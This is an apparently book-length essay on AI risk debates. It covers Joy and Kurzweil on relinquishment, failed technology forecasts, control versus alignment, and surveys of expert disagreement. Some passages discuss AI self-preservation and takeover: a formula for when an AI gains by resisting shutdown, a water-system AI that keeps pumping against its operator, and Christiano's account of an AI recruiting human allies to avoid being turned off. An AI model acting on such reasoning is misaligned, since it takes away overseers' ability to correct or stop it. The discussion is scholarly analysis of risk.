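This design is better protected than Google Maps against developing goals of its own, but its safety depends just as much on the person using it. Someone could ask Scientist AI which action would be most likely to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. A short program could run that loop in the person's place, and the combination would be an agent. The design also wouldn't remove hazardous knowledge, because a system that could explain how to cure any disease would contain a great deal of knowledge about how to cause one. A company would still have to control access to it, as with biology and software.

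If anyone can turn a tool into an agent, good design isn't enough, and somebody has to stop people from doing it. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023, revised 2025) called on governments to close the "gates" to AI that is at once autonomous, general and more intelligent than people. Developers could still legally build systems with only some of these properties, such as AlphaFold or a general assistant of about human ability. Aguirre accepts on the essay's website that hard global limits would need international cooperation, though "less than one might think". Humanity could later decide to go further if it had strong guarantees of safety.

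Vinge's objection to bans applies to this proposal too, since a country that secretly broke the agreement could gain an enormous advantage. Cheating is riskier today because the largest AI systems need a vast number of chips, which would be hard to hide. But developers keep finding ways to get more out of each chip, so the limit would have to become stricter every year. The proposal also doesn't rule out gradual disempowerment, which many systems of roughly human ability would be enough to cause. Aguirre concedes that the AI he would allow "would still pose many risks".

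Developers could leave out autonomy more easily than the other two things that benefits and dangers might share, but everyone would lose more without it. Without agents, people would have to direct medical experiments themselves, and progress would probably be slower than Amodei hopes. If people could reliably control agents, which is a separate question, they would not have to give them up.

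## Kurzweil and Joy: agreement on power, disagreement on what to do

In 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in public with Ray Kurzweil, who had invented a reading machine for the blind and now wrote about the future. Joy thought people should give up research that could become too dangerous, while Kurzweil thought that abandoning whole fields would do more harm than good. They largely agreed about how powerful the technology would become, because Joy's expectations came mostly from Kurzweil.

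### A conversation in a hotel bar

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, dates his alarm to a technology conference in autumn 1998 where he and Kurzweil both spoke. In the hotel bar, Kurzweil resumed an argument with the philosopher John Searle, who was sitting with Joy. Kurzweil said technology would improve faster and faster, and people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle replied that this couldn't happen because robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had always thought of intelligent robots as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor. Searle's objection was little comfort, since a robot doesn't need to be conscious to replace people.

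Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which described a utopia in which people become nearly immortal by merging with machines. Joy felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the dangers, and was most troubled by a passage quoted in the book. It describes two possible outcomes if machines can do everything better than people. If the machines make their own decisions, people come to depend on them until turning them off "would amount to suicide". If a small elite keeps control of the machines, it no longer needs anyone else's labour, and may kill the rest of humanity or keep them like domestic animals.

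Readers had to turn the page to learn that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning. Kaczynski's first case is much like gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues described thirty years later. In the formulas given earlier, the first case is a failure of C, and rule by a ruthless elite is a failure of G.

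Joy found more support in *Robot*, a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec noted that after a land bridge joined North and South America, northern mammals wiped out almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. He argued that in a completely free market, robots would do the same to people by bidding up the price of matter, energy and space until nobody could afford to live. He thought governments could tax the robots' industries and support people in comfort, "perhaps for a long while". Joy then consulted his friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, who said that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis may well be right, but people can get used to harmful changes too.

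### Joy's argument for relinquishment

Joy was worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, which aims to build things molecule by molecule. His argument runs as follows:

1. Products of all three technologies will be able to copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but one self-copying robot or germ can become many.
2. Misusing them will take only knowledge. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities, which governments can guard.
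3. Small groups or single people will therefore be able to cause destruction on a scale that once required a state, whether deliberately or by accident.
4. Nobody can build adequate defences in time, and the defences might be as dangerous as the threat.
5. The only realistic alternative is relinquishment, which means limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

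The second step only partly fits AI, because training a leading model takes a vast number of chips as well as knowledge. Running a copy of a released model, however, takes far fewer chips.

Joy cited the renunciation of biological weapons as a precedent. The United States had given them up unilaterally, reasoning that they were hard to invent but easy for others to copy, and a 1972 treaty then banned them. The secret Soviet programme shows that a ban can fail even when the banned product has almost no peaceful use. Joy admitted that his proposal would be harder to enforce, because the same laboratories would produce medicines and weapons. Inspectors would need access to private companies on an unprecedented scale, and scientists would need to be willing to report their employers.

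Joy also didn't list the research to abandon. He wrote that people might understand what to relinquish once they had agreed on where they were going and why. That leaves out the hardest part of the policy, which is deciding where to draw the line between research into new plagues, which almost everyone would give up, and molecular biology as a whole, which hardly anyone would.

### The law of accelerating returns

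Kurzweil bases his expectation of powerful technology on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues that people use each generation of technology to build the next, so progress speeds up (Kurzweil, 2001, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*). Each method eventually reaches its limits, and a new one takes over. Computing moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and then integrated circuits. Across a century of such machines, he found that the computing speed a dollar could buy doubled every three years at first, every two years by mid-century and every year by 2001.

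He offers a simple model. Let V be the computing power a dollar buys, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N the amount that people spend on computing. Then, with constants a and b:

V = aW

rate of growth of W = b × N × V

If N stays the same, knowledge and computing power grow exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If N also grows exponentially, the doublings get closer together. The second equation assumes that twice as much computing produces new knowledge twice as fast. If discoveries get harder, so that doubling the computing less than doubles the pace of discovery, the doublings stop getting closer together. Whether this happens is uncertain in much the same way as the value of r in Good's intelligence explosion.

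Kurzweil extended the argument from computers to technology in general, and he thought its rate of progress was doubling every decade. The 21st century would then contain about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. He seems to assume that the pace jumps at the start of each decade. If it rises smoothly, the total is nearer 15,000 years, which hardly affects his conclusion. A more serious problem is that nobody has a unit for technological progress in general. We can count calculations per dollar, but it is unclear how many years of progress the discovery of antibiotics was worth.

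Kurzweil predicted from the trend in computing that $1,000 would buy as much computing power as a human brain around 2023, and as much as all human brains around 2049. He recognised that hardware alone wouldn't produce intelligence, and expected engineers to learn the rest by scanning the brain in detail. He thought progress would become so fast that it would "literally get out of our control". This didn't alarm him, because he expected people to merge with the machines, so that the new intelligence would still belong to human civilisation. Joy thought people who had copied themselves into machines would probably no longer be human in any sense we understand.

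### A dispute about granularity

In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) complains that audiences expected him to attack Joy, when he usually ended up defending Joy. In one debate, a Nobel Prize winner dismissed Joy's fears by saying nobody would see self-replicating nanomachines for a hundred years. Kurzweil answered that a hundred years of progress at the current pace would take only 25 calendar years. (If the pace doubled smoothly, it would take about 30.) He thought such sceptics were shortsighted.

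Kurzweil also accepted that the benefits and risks of technology are entangled, and he too quoted Kaczynski, in this case on how modern medicine depends on the whole technological system. Kaczynski concluded that people should give up all of it. Kurzweil thought the benefits were much larger than the harms, and asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that researchers were cancelling all bioengineered treatments because somebody might misuse the same methods. He wrote that any disagreement with Joy was over the "granularity" of relinquishment, meaning how broad a ban should be.

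Kurzweil and Joy may not even have disagreed much about the odds of survival. Joy quotes Kurzweil as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which allows for almost a 50% chance of failure. Joy gave no figure himself, but he cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of extinction is at least 30%.

Their disagreement is easier to see with a formula. Let p be the chance of disaster if research continues with Kurzweil's safeguards, and q the chance if people try to relinquish it. If D measures how bad the disaster would be and B the value of the benefits they would lose, relinquishment is worth attempting when

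(p − q) × D > B

Joy thought that relinquishment would make disaster much less likely. Kurzweil thought that a broad ban would mean giving up large benefits and might make disaster more likely, in which case the ban would be a mistake however terrible the disaster. So two people can agree on how likely disaster is without a ban, and on how bad it would be, and still recommend opposite policies.

### Would a ban drive research underground?

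Kurzweil expected broad bans to backfire mainly because research would continue in secret. Responsible scientists would obey the bans, leaving terrorists with "a monopoly on deadly expertise".

Joy's own argument strengthens this objection. If dangerous work needs only knowledge and cheap equipment, inspectors will struggle to find it, but so will the regulators and police that Kurzweil proposed. A ban would also deprive secret groups of the discoveries, trained staff and cheap tools they could otherwise take from a large legal industry. The argument that a ban would drive work underground is weakest where progress depends on big facilities, as it does for leading AI models.

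Max More, a philosopher who promoted the use of technology to overcome human limits, went further than Kurzweil. In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he thought a global ban had practically no chance of success, and that a partial ban would disarm responsible people and leave dangerous abilities to everyone else. He wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster to defend themselves. Every country that reasons this way gives its rivals a reason to do the same, so the policy could increase the danger it is meant to reduce.

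More also compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a person believes in God because the possible punishment for not believing is infinite. The comparison isn't quite fair, since Joy was relying on Leslie's 30% and not on a tiny chance of an infinite loss. More's stronger argument is that relinquishment would slow medical research, so more people would die of ageing and disease. He called these daily deaths a "serial extinction". He added that he valued progress above mere survival and would not necessarily choose relinquishment even if it improved humanity's odds of surviving, so evidence about those odds would not settle that disagreement with Joy.

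### The computer-virus comparison

Kurzweil's test case was computer viruses, which already copied themselves. People had feared that they would destroy computer networks, but antivirus programs and other defences had kept the damage below 0.1 per cent of the benefit of computers. He expected the objection that computer viruses don't kill people, but thought it strengthened his case. Because viruses are seldom deadly, he argued, more people are willing to release them and defenders are fairly relaxed. People would put far more effort into fighting something lethal.

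That is partly right, but even an intense effort can be too slow. An antivirus company can copy a new defence to millions of machines in hours, and the owner of a ruined computer can restore it from a backup. The response to Covid-19 was as intense as Kurzweil could have wanted and produced working vaccines in under a year, but the disease still killed millions of people. Computer security has also improved largely by learning from successful attacks, and people could not learn that way from a plague that killed most of them.

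Fewer people would release a deadly pathogen than a computer virus, but that lowers only the number of attacks. If attacks were a thousand times rarer but each did a million times more damage, the total expected damage would still be a thousand times greater. Even in computing, the balance between attack and defense may be changing, since AI is now finding software flaws faster than people fix them.

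### Narrow bans

Kurzweil supported what he called fine-grained relinquishment. His main example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, Eric Drexler's organisation, asking nanotechnologists not to build machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle had proposed that self-copying machines carry no copying instructions but fetch them from a secure central computer. If the machines started to spread, their owners could stop sending the instructions. This method doesn't work in ordinary biology, because living cells carry their own instructions.

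A narrow ban is a small burden on companies, because they can still make nearly everything they want. People also gain less by breaking it, since a safer design can do most of the same things. But as More pointed out, careless or hostile developers can ignore a guideline. It protects mainly against accidents, while Joy also worried about people who would use the technology to commit murder.

Narrow bans are harder to design for AI. In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, Kurzweil (2024) writes that it is very difficult to usefully restrict any fundamental AI capability, because the idea of general intelligence is so broad. Others are now trying to work out how narrow the limits should be. Altman, who calls himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist", said in December 2026 that he was not highly confident that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help, would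 go well for people. Sanders reports that Altman wants limits on how fast and how far this process may go. Such limits would fit Kurzweil's kind of relinquishment, since they would restrict one activity rather than AI research as a whole.

### The 1918 influenza genome

In October 2005 Joy and Kurzweil agreed that access to the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people, should be restricted. Scientists had reconstructed the virus, and the US health department had published its full genome on the internet. In *A recipe for destruction*, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called publishing it "extremely foolish". They thought the genome was more dangerous than the design of an atomic bomb, because a terrorist would need no plutonium and could modify an ordinary flu virus with the eight published genes. They estimated that a bomb in a city could kill up to a million people,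 and a released virus tens of millions.

Kurzweil and Joy suggested publishing particular findings, such as a mutation that might explain why the virus was so deadly, and sharing the full sequence only with researchers who gave security assurances, but they did not ask scientists to stop studying the virus. Twenty years later, O'Brien and colleagues made a similar suggestion for AI models' knowledge of biology. Kurzweil and Joy also called for international agreements and a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against viruses.

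This proposal was closer to Kurzweil's position of 2000 than to Joy's, because it combined a narrow restriction with a large defensive effort, and Joy had written five years earlier that defences could not arrive in time. But it also applied Joy's principle that some knowledge is too dangerous to spread freely. Kurzweil and Joy admitted that withdrawing a published genome was like trying to get horses back into a barn. Nobody is known to have used the genome in an attack since. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that publishing it was safe, because even a disaster with a 1% chance each year would probably not happen in twenty years.

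### The critics who looked outside the technology

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, accused both the optimists and the pessimists of "tunnel vision" in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They argued that both sides watched the technology and ignored the governments, courts, customers and protesters who would change its course. They wrote that futurists tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were easy.

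*Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) supports this with failed predictions. In 1940 a physicist predicted that uranium would soon heat people's homes and power their cars. In 1974 some experts still expected about 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but there were only about 100. Genetically modified food looked unstoppable until farmers, shoppers and regulators turned against it. Thomas Malthus calculated in the 18th century that by 2000 the population would be 256 times larger and food production only nine times larger. Instead, the population grew about sixfold, and the food supply kept up.

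Brown and Duguid also doubted that self-copying machines would spread out of control, because anything that replicates depends on its surroundings, which people can change. Better sanitation, for example, limits a germ's spread without changing the germ. They thought early nanomachines and robots would be fragile and would survive only in carefully controlled conditions.

Their examples show that society can redirect a technology, but not that it reliably will. Protesters helped slow the spread of nuclear power stations, yet several more countries acquired nuclear weapons. Resistance works best when a company needs a site, a licence or willing customers, and much less well when a laboratory or a terrorist can act without anyone's permission.

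Brown and Duguid had their own narrow view of AI, and they too extrapolated, by treating its limits in 2000 as lasting. They wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language skills or common sense of a five-year-old, and they doubted that robots could learn in any significant way. Chatbots have since disproved the claim about language, and learning made those chatbots possible.

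They didn't want people to ignore Joy. They called warnings like his "self-unfulfilling prophecies" because people who hear them can act to prevent the disaster. Such warnings are hard to judge afterwards, because if the disaster doesn't happen, people may have prevented it or it may never have been likely.

Michael Dertouzos, who ran the computer science laboratory at MIT, rejected both Joy's policy and the confident forecasts behind it. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Kurzweil quotes him as arguing that faster chips won't necessarily be smarter, let alone copy themselves. Kurzweil replied that machines were already getting smarter, citing a conversation he had with a German speaker through translation software. He added that a machine can be dangerous without human-level intelligence, as computer viruses are.

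Dertouzos answered that exponential change does not extend to the people who use technology. Word processors, for instance, hadn't helped anyone write better than Socrates or Descartes. This is a good objection when technology only helps people work, but a weaker one when machines do the whole job. He also thought there was no basis for predicting whether machine intelligence would arrive, and that anyone who made a prediction either way was stating a belief. That was reasonable at the time, but it gave no grounds for dismissing Joy's warning, which required only that machine intelligence be a serious possibility.

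Dertouzos also compared technology to an axe, which can build a house or kill an enemy. He thought the ratio of good to evil uses would stay constant because the ratio of good to evil people does. Even if that is true, more powerful technology lets one evil person do more harm. If one person in a million wanted to kill as many others as possible, the world would have about 8,000 such people. Police could deal with them if they had only axes, but a single one with an engineered plague might cause a catastrophe.

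### What happened to the forecasts

Joy and Kurzweil did best on AI and worst on nanotechnology:

| Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Supercomputers match a brain's computing power by 2010 (Kurzweil, 2001) | About three years late |
| $1,000 buys a brain's computing power around 2023 (Kurzweil, 2001) | Missed by a factor of ten or more |
| A strong rise in the stock market over the next several years (Kurzweil, 2001) | Wrong |
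| A breakthrough to molecular assemblers within about 20 years (Joy, 2000) | Has not happened |
| Nanobots that can scan a living brain by 2030 (Kurzweil, 2001) | No sign of them |
| Human-level AI by 2029 (Kurzweil, 1999) | Still open |

The hardware rows use Kurzweil's own estimate of the brain, 20 million billion calculations per second. He thought even a large error would move his dates by only a few years, so missing by a factor of ten doesn't refute the trend. The stock-market forecast is more damaging, because he derived it from the same law. He wrote that share prices should triple once investors understood exponential growth, and argued that the boom of the 1990s was not a bubble. But the Nasdaq had peaked in March 2000 and didn't return to that level until 2015, according to Pethokoukis in *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later*.

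Pethokoukis, who wants faster technological progress, also points out that Joy's nanomachines are still science fiction and that gene editing looks more promising than frightening. He suggests that Joy's essay may have helped to keep the nanomachines from being built, by discouraging the US government's nanotechnology programme from pursuing self-copying machines. If so, Joy's warning helped to prevent what it predicted, and people lost the benefits of the machines as well as avoiding the danger. But the machines may simply have been too hard to build.

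The failed forecasts about nanotechnology are another reason to put less trust in the two men's agreement. A physicist told Joy in 1999 that molecular electronics had become practical, but Joy took much of the rest of his view from Kurzweil and from Drexler's books. The Nobel Prize winner who expected self-replicating nanomachines to take a hundred years hasn't been proved wrong yet.

In his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil reviews his 1999 prediction that AI would reach human level by 2029. After AI's recent progress, that date seems much less eccentric than it did in 1999. The economist John Quiggin remains unconvinced, and in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026) he compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which always seems to be 20 years away.

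The 2024 book also has a chapter on dangers, including nuclear war, new pathogens, grey goo (tiny self-copying machines that consume everything) and AI itself. In the extract published as *The Promise and Peril of AI*, Kurzweil calls himself "cautiously optimistic", partly because people chose not to fight the nuclear war that almost everyone around him had expected. He concedes that people won't fully understand most of a superintelligent AI's decisions. He also expects human thinking to be largely non-biological by the late 2030s. He still saw AI as part of humanity in November 2026, when he told Fortune for *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* that it "did not come from Mars".

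This hope depends on the order in which the technologies arrive. Kurzweil expected tiny machines in the brain to let people grow more intelligent along with their computers. AI has kept roughly to his timetable but the brain machines have not, so people may face superhuman AI before they can merge with it. They would then be much closer to the situation that Moravec described and Joy feared, with humans on one side and more capable machines on the other.

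## Whether control, not power, divides optimists from pessimists

In several well-known disputes, AI optimists and pessimists both expect overwhelmingly powerful AI and disagree largely about whether people can control it. In the formulas given earlier, they agree about P and differ about C. This is a popular explanation of the whole quarrel, but studies of experts and forecasters show that the two camps also disagree about how soon AI will become powerful and how much it could do with its power.

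### Control, alignment and docility

Suppose an AI system runs a city's water supply, and the chief engineer tells it to stop pumping from the river.

- She has control if she can make the pumping stop whatever the system does, for instance by closing a valve by hand.
- The system is docile if it stops because she told it to, and doesn't look for a way round the order. AI researchers usually call this corrigibility.
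- The system is aligned if it pursues what she intends, or what is good for the city.

Suppose the operator of a city's water system misreads a pollution report and orders the AI running the pumps to stop, which would leave a hospital without water. A docile AI may warn her, but it then stops. An AI aligned only with the good of the city has a reason to keep pumping. An AI that is neither docile nor aligned is still under control as long as the shutoff valve works.

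The valve is enough to control a weak system, but pessimists expect a superintelligence to anticipate it and find a way round it. People would then have to rely on docility or alignment built in before the system became that capable. Good's proviso that the machine be docile was already a condition on how it behaves rather than on the strength of its containment.

### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

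When people in this debate say an AI system wants an outcome, they usually mean that it reliably acts to bring that outcome about, whether or not it feels anything.

The orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom named in 2012, is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. A programmer can set a strong chess engine to lose as fast as possible, and it will use the same skill to do so. Shivaune Field quotes Hinton as saying in Toronto that "being intelligent and wanting what we want [are] two very different things".

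The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible, so it doesn't show that developers will build AI with bad goals. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador also separated intelligence from motives. They argued that people have a drive to dominate because they evolved as social animals, and that AI, which didn't evolve, need not have it. So high intelligence alone is no reason to hope that a machine will be kind or to fear that it will seek power.

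One reason to fear powerful AI is instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different goals will tend to adopt the same sub-goals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, because these help with nearly any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has a reason to avoid being shut down because it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

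The argument is easier to assess with some symbols. Let p be the chance that a system achieves its goal if it keeps running, and q the chance if people switch it off. Let r be the chance that it succeeds if it resists being switched off, and k what it risks by trying, since its developers might retrain it. It has a reason to resist when

r × (p − q) > k

Suppose resisting human control serves an AI's goal only if its chance of getting away with it is above 20%. A system with a 10% chance should then obey, and one with a 90% chance should resist, even though both have the same goal. This is why pessimists are not much reassured when today's AI behaves well.

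The formula also shows when the argument is weak. If another copy could finish the job just as well, p and q are almost equal and the system gains little by resisting. If stopping when told is part of the goal, resisting defeats the goal. And a system might not weigh consequences in this way. Instrumental convergence is most worrying for a system that plans far ahead in pursuit of an open-ended goal, which is also the kind that could run a company or a research programme.

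### Why pessimists expect to lose control

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, make the most extreme case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument has four main steps:

1. Developers grow modern AI instead of designing it. They choose a training process, which adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, but nobody knows what most of the numbers do.
2. Training rewards behaviour, which doesn't settle what the system will want. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for eating energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy.
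3. A superintelligence with strange goals would have no use for people, but it would have uses for the resources they live on, and it could take them.
4. There is no second try. People can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, and must then trust those methods on the first system that could.

Soares develops the first step in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. He argues that the fastest way to build more powerful AI reveals little about how it works, and that without a science of artificial minds the prospects for aligning it are "quite dim".

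The sweetener example shows that training can produce goals nobody intended, but not how far those goals will be from the intended ones. AI researcher Quintin Pope reasonably objects that evolution couldn't make early humans want to spread their genes, because they had no idea what genes were. But a language model learns a lot about human values from its training text, he argues, so training can use that knowledge to shape the model's goals. Pessimists answer that a system can know what people value without caring about it, just as a con man can understand his victims.

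Successful tests can't fully answer the fourth step, because that step is about what such tests can show. But it assumes a fairly sharp line between systems that couldn't take over and systems that could. If AI improves slowly, some systems might try to take over too early and fail, which would give people a warning and something to study.

Christiano shares many of these worries without the near-certainty. He told Patel that the risk of a takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly more than 10% if companies went at full speed. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI on people's ratings of its answers. He objects to relying on it because it rewards a high score, which a system can get without trying to help anyone. He expects better grading to work for the next few generations of models. After that, the hope is that AI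 systems will find a solution themselves, which is circular in the same way as Good's proviso.

*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the board member on AI companies' work on better algorithms: "I think they should stop that right now." He wants them to wait until they can protect their models from theft.

Christiano also explained how people might fail to use an off switch that still worked. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he thinks an AI resisting control could recruit human allies and exploit disagreements between governments, companies and the public. If a government tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether the AI was the problem or the government was abusing its power. Someone would have to decide to turn off an AI that runs much of the economy, and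 half the country might oppose the decision.

Paul Christiano used to be more hopeful. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he suggested that if people tried, they could breed animals that were somewhat smarter than humans and also friendly and docile. He said he might change his mind depending on whether AI systems became deceptive and how they responded to simple oversight, among other things. Wells reports that in Toronto, Christiano called the developments of the previous three to six months "extremely alarming".

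### Why optimists expect to keep it

Pope and Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, gave the most detailed reply to the pessimists in their essay *AI is easy to control* (2023). They put the chance that AI causes human extinction at about 1%, not counting deliberate misuse, and called this "a tail risk worth considering". They compare AI with people, whom parents and governments already manage to control fairly well with much cruder methods. Their main arguments are these:

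- Developers can read and change every number in an AI system. No parent can do that to a child's brain.
- They can put a system through millions of situations and erase its memory after each, so it can't adapt to the tests.
- Training tends to dismantle a secret plan, because it can reuse that part of the network for something that improves performance.
- Each generation of controllable AI can help people control the next.

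In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Soares answered the first argument by saying that there is "a huge gap" between having the numbers and understanding them, and that research into the inner workings of AI is slow. Pope replied that this missed the point, because developers can change a network directly through training without understanding it. Breeders similarly produced gentle dogs without knowing any genetics, but they could see whether a dog was gentle, and the dogs didn't know that breeders were choosing which ones to keep.

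The argument about generations is powerful if it works, because it would apply to AI of any ability. But each step must be very reliable. If each generation has a 99% chance of controlling the next, the chain has an 82% chance of surviving 20 generations. At 95% per generation, the chance is only 36%. Belrose and Pope would presumably say that people could notice a failure and repair it, which is true as long as the uncontrolled generation doesn't stop them.

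In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen calls AI mathematics and code, "owned by people, used by people, controlled by people", and dismisses the idea that it will develop murderous motives. People do own AI, but they may not be able to control it. A computer virus is also code, and its author often can't stop it once it has spread. LeCun's answer is more practical and technical. He thinks engineers will make AI safe by steady refinement, as they did with jet engines, and he wants systems that can act only within built-in objectives and guardrails.

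The two sides' answers can be set next to each other:

| Question | Pessimists | Optimists |
|---|---|---|
| Will training produce the goals developers intend? | Probably not, because it rewards behaviour and high scores | Near enough, because it reshapes the system directly (Belrose and Pope) |
| Will AI seek power? | Yes, because power helps with most goals | No, because that drive comes from evolution (LeCun and Andreessen) |
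| Do tests on weaker AI tell us about stronger AI? | Not reliably, because a stronger system has more to gain by resisting | Yes, if each system is only a little stronger than the last |
| Can AI help people control AI? | It is the main hope, but a shaky one (Christiano) | Yes, generation after generation (Belrose and Pope) |

These apparent disagreements about C are partly disagreements about power. The answers about testing depend heavily on how fast AI improves, and speed of improvement is one of the kinds of power distinguished earlier. Belrose thinks a sudden leap in ability is very unlikely. Someone who expected AI to go from human level to far beyond it in a month would have much less faith in repeated testing and repair, even if they accepted everything Belrose and Pope wrote about training.

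### Do the camps agree about power?

People have imagined AI's benefits and dangers as a matter of control for a long time. Around 1950, according to Oxford University Press (2018), British newspapers warned that the "controlled monster" of the new electronic computers might become "the monster in control". Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works and sorted what they found into four pairs:

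| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Much longer lives | Losing one's identity |
| A life free of work | Becoming redundant |
| Machines that fulfil every desire | People no longer needing one another |
| Power over others | Machines that rise up against us |

Cave and Dihal argue that control decides whether the hope or the fear in each pair comes true. This fits the idea that the two forecasts share a premise, but it can't show that real optimists and pessimists agree about power. Writers seldom tell stories about disappointing AI, so AI's power is a given in most of the stories Cave and Dihal studied.

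In *What the AI debate is really about*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias (2024) argues that the two sides mostly do not agree about how powerful AI will become. He says that few of the people who worry about AI think humanity is doomed, and that most of their opponents "are not, fundamentally, AI optimists — they are superintelligence skeptics", excited about AI the way investors were excited about smartphones. If he is right, the dispute is mainly about AI's power, and debating whether AI can be switched off will persuade hardly anyone. His claim is an impression from reading and conversation, so it needs checking against surveys.

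A single estimate of the chance of doom reveals little about whether people disagree over AI's power or its control, because a low figure could come from a low probability that AI becomes powerful (P) or a high probability that humans control it (C). *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives estimates ranging from 0% for LeCun, through about 50% for Hinton and Christiano, to almost 100% for Yudkowsky. Breaking these figures into component probabilities, as the paper does, requires guesswork.

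Severin Field asked about the components more directly. His survey, which found the "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" clusters described earlier, went by email to 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists, and asked people to rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These were the average ratings for five of them:

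| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

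Safety researchers and academics disagree strongly about whether people can turn AI off, which supports the claim that control divides them. But they disagree almost as much about how near AGI is and whether present methods will produce it. They come closest to agreeing that AI will develop a drive to preserve itself, which suggests that their dispute isn't about AI's goals. Many academics seem to expect this drive but still believe people can turn AI off.

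The sample had only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, so the exact gaps are unreliable. Severin Field suspects that scepticism comes partly from unfamiliarity. Of the people who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But worried people are also more likely to read about safety. Field also gave each respondent a randomly chosen short text to read, one of which was Joy's essay. None clearly changed people's minds, though a few minutes of reading is a weak test.

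A much longer attempt at persuasion changed little more. In 2023, for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, to read, argue and make forecasts for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
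|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (start) | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same (end) | 20% | 0.12% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The third row is the best evidence that beliefs about AI's power don't divide the two groups. Both were about 90% sure that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. If that counts as P, differences over P can't explain why one group's risk estimate was more than 150 times the other's.

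The fourth row suggests that beliefs about power also divide the two groups. The sceptics expected AI to become better than people at nearly all paid intellectual work, but thought it would then take centuries to run the world. Some argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do great harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still need humans. Rosenberg and colleagues found four main sources of disagreement: how long AI will take to get far beyond human ability, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for it, and how well society will respond. The questions about goals and society's response concern control, while the other two concern how soon AI will become powerful and how much it could do with that power.

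Some of the gap comes from the question Rosenberg and colleagues asked, which counted only extinction or a collapse that leaves humanity tiny or extremely poor for a million years. It excluded a takeover that left billions of people alive and comfortable, which Christiano would count as a disaster. The researchers also chose participants for their opposing views and recruited the concerned group partly through the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, so their estimates don't represent experts in general.

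The participants' starting points differed too. The sceptics assumed the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that when humans arrived on most continents, many large animals died out. Arguments didn't settle which comparison was better, but the sceptics said real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their views. One of the questions that best divided the groups was whether, by 2030, an evaluator such as METR would find AI with dangerous abilities like copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Even so, learning the answer would be expected to close only about 1.2 points of a gap of nearly 23.

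### What AI systems did in 2026

There was little direct evidence about control until recently. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) described broad agreement among experts that the AI of the time was too weak to pose a significant risk of loss of control.

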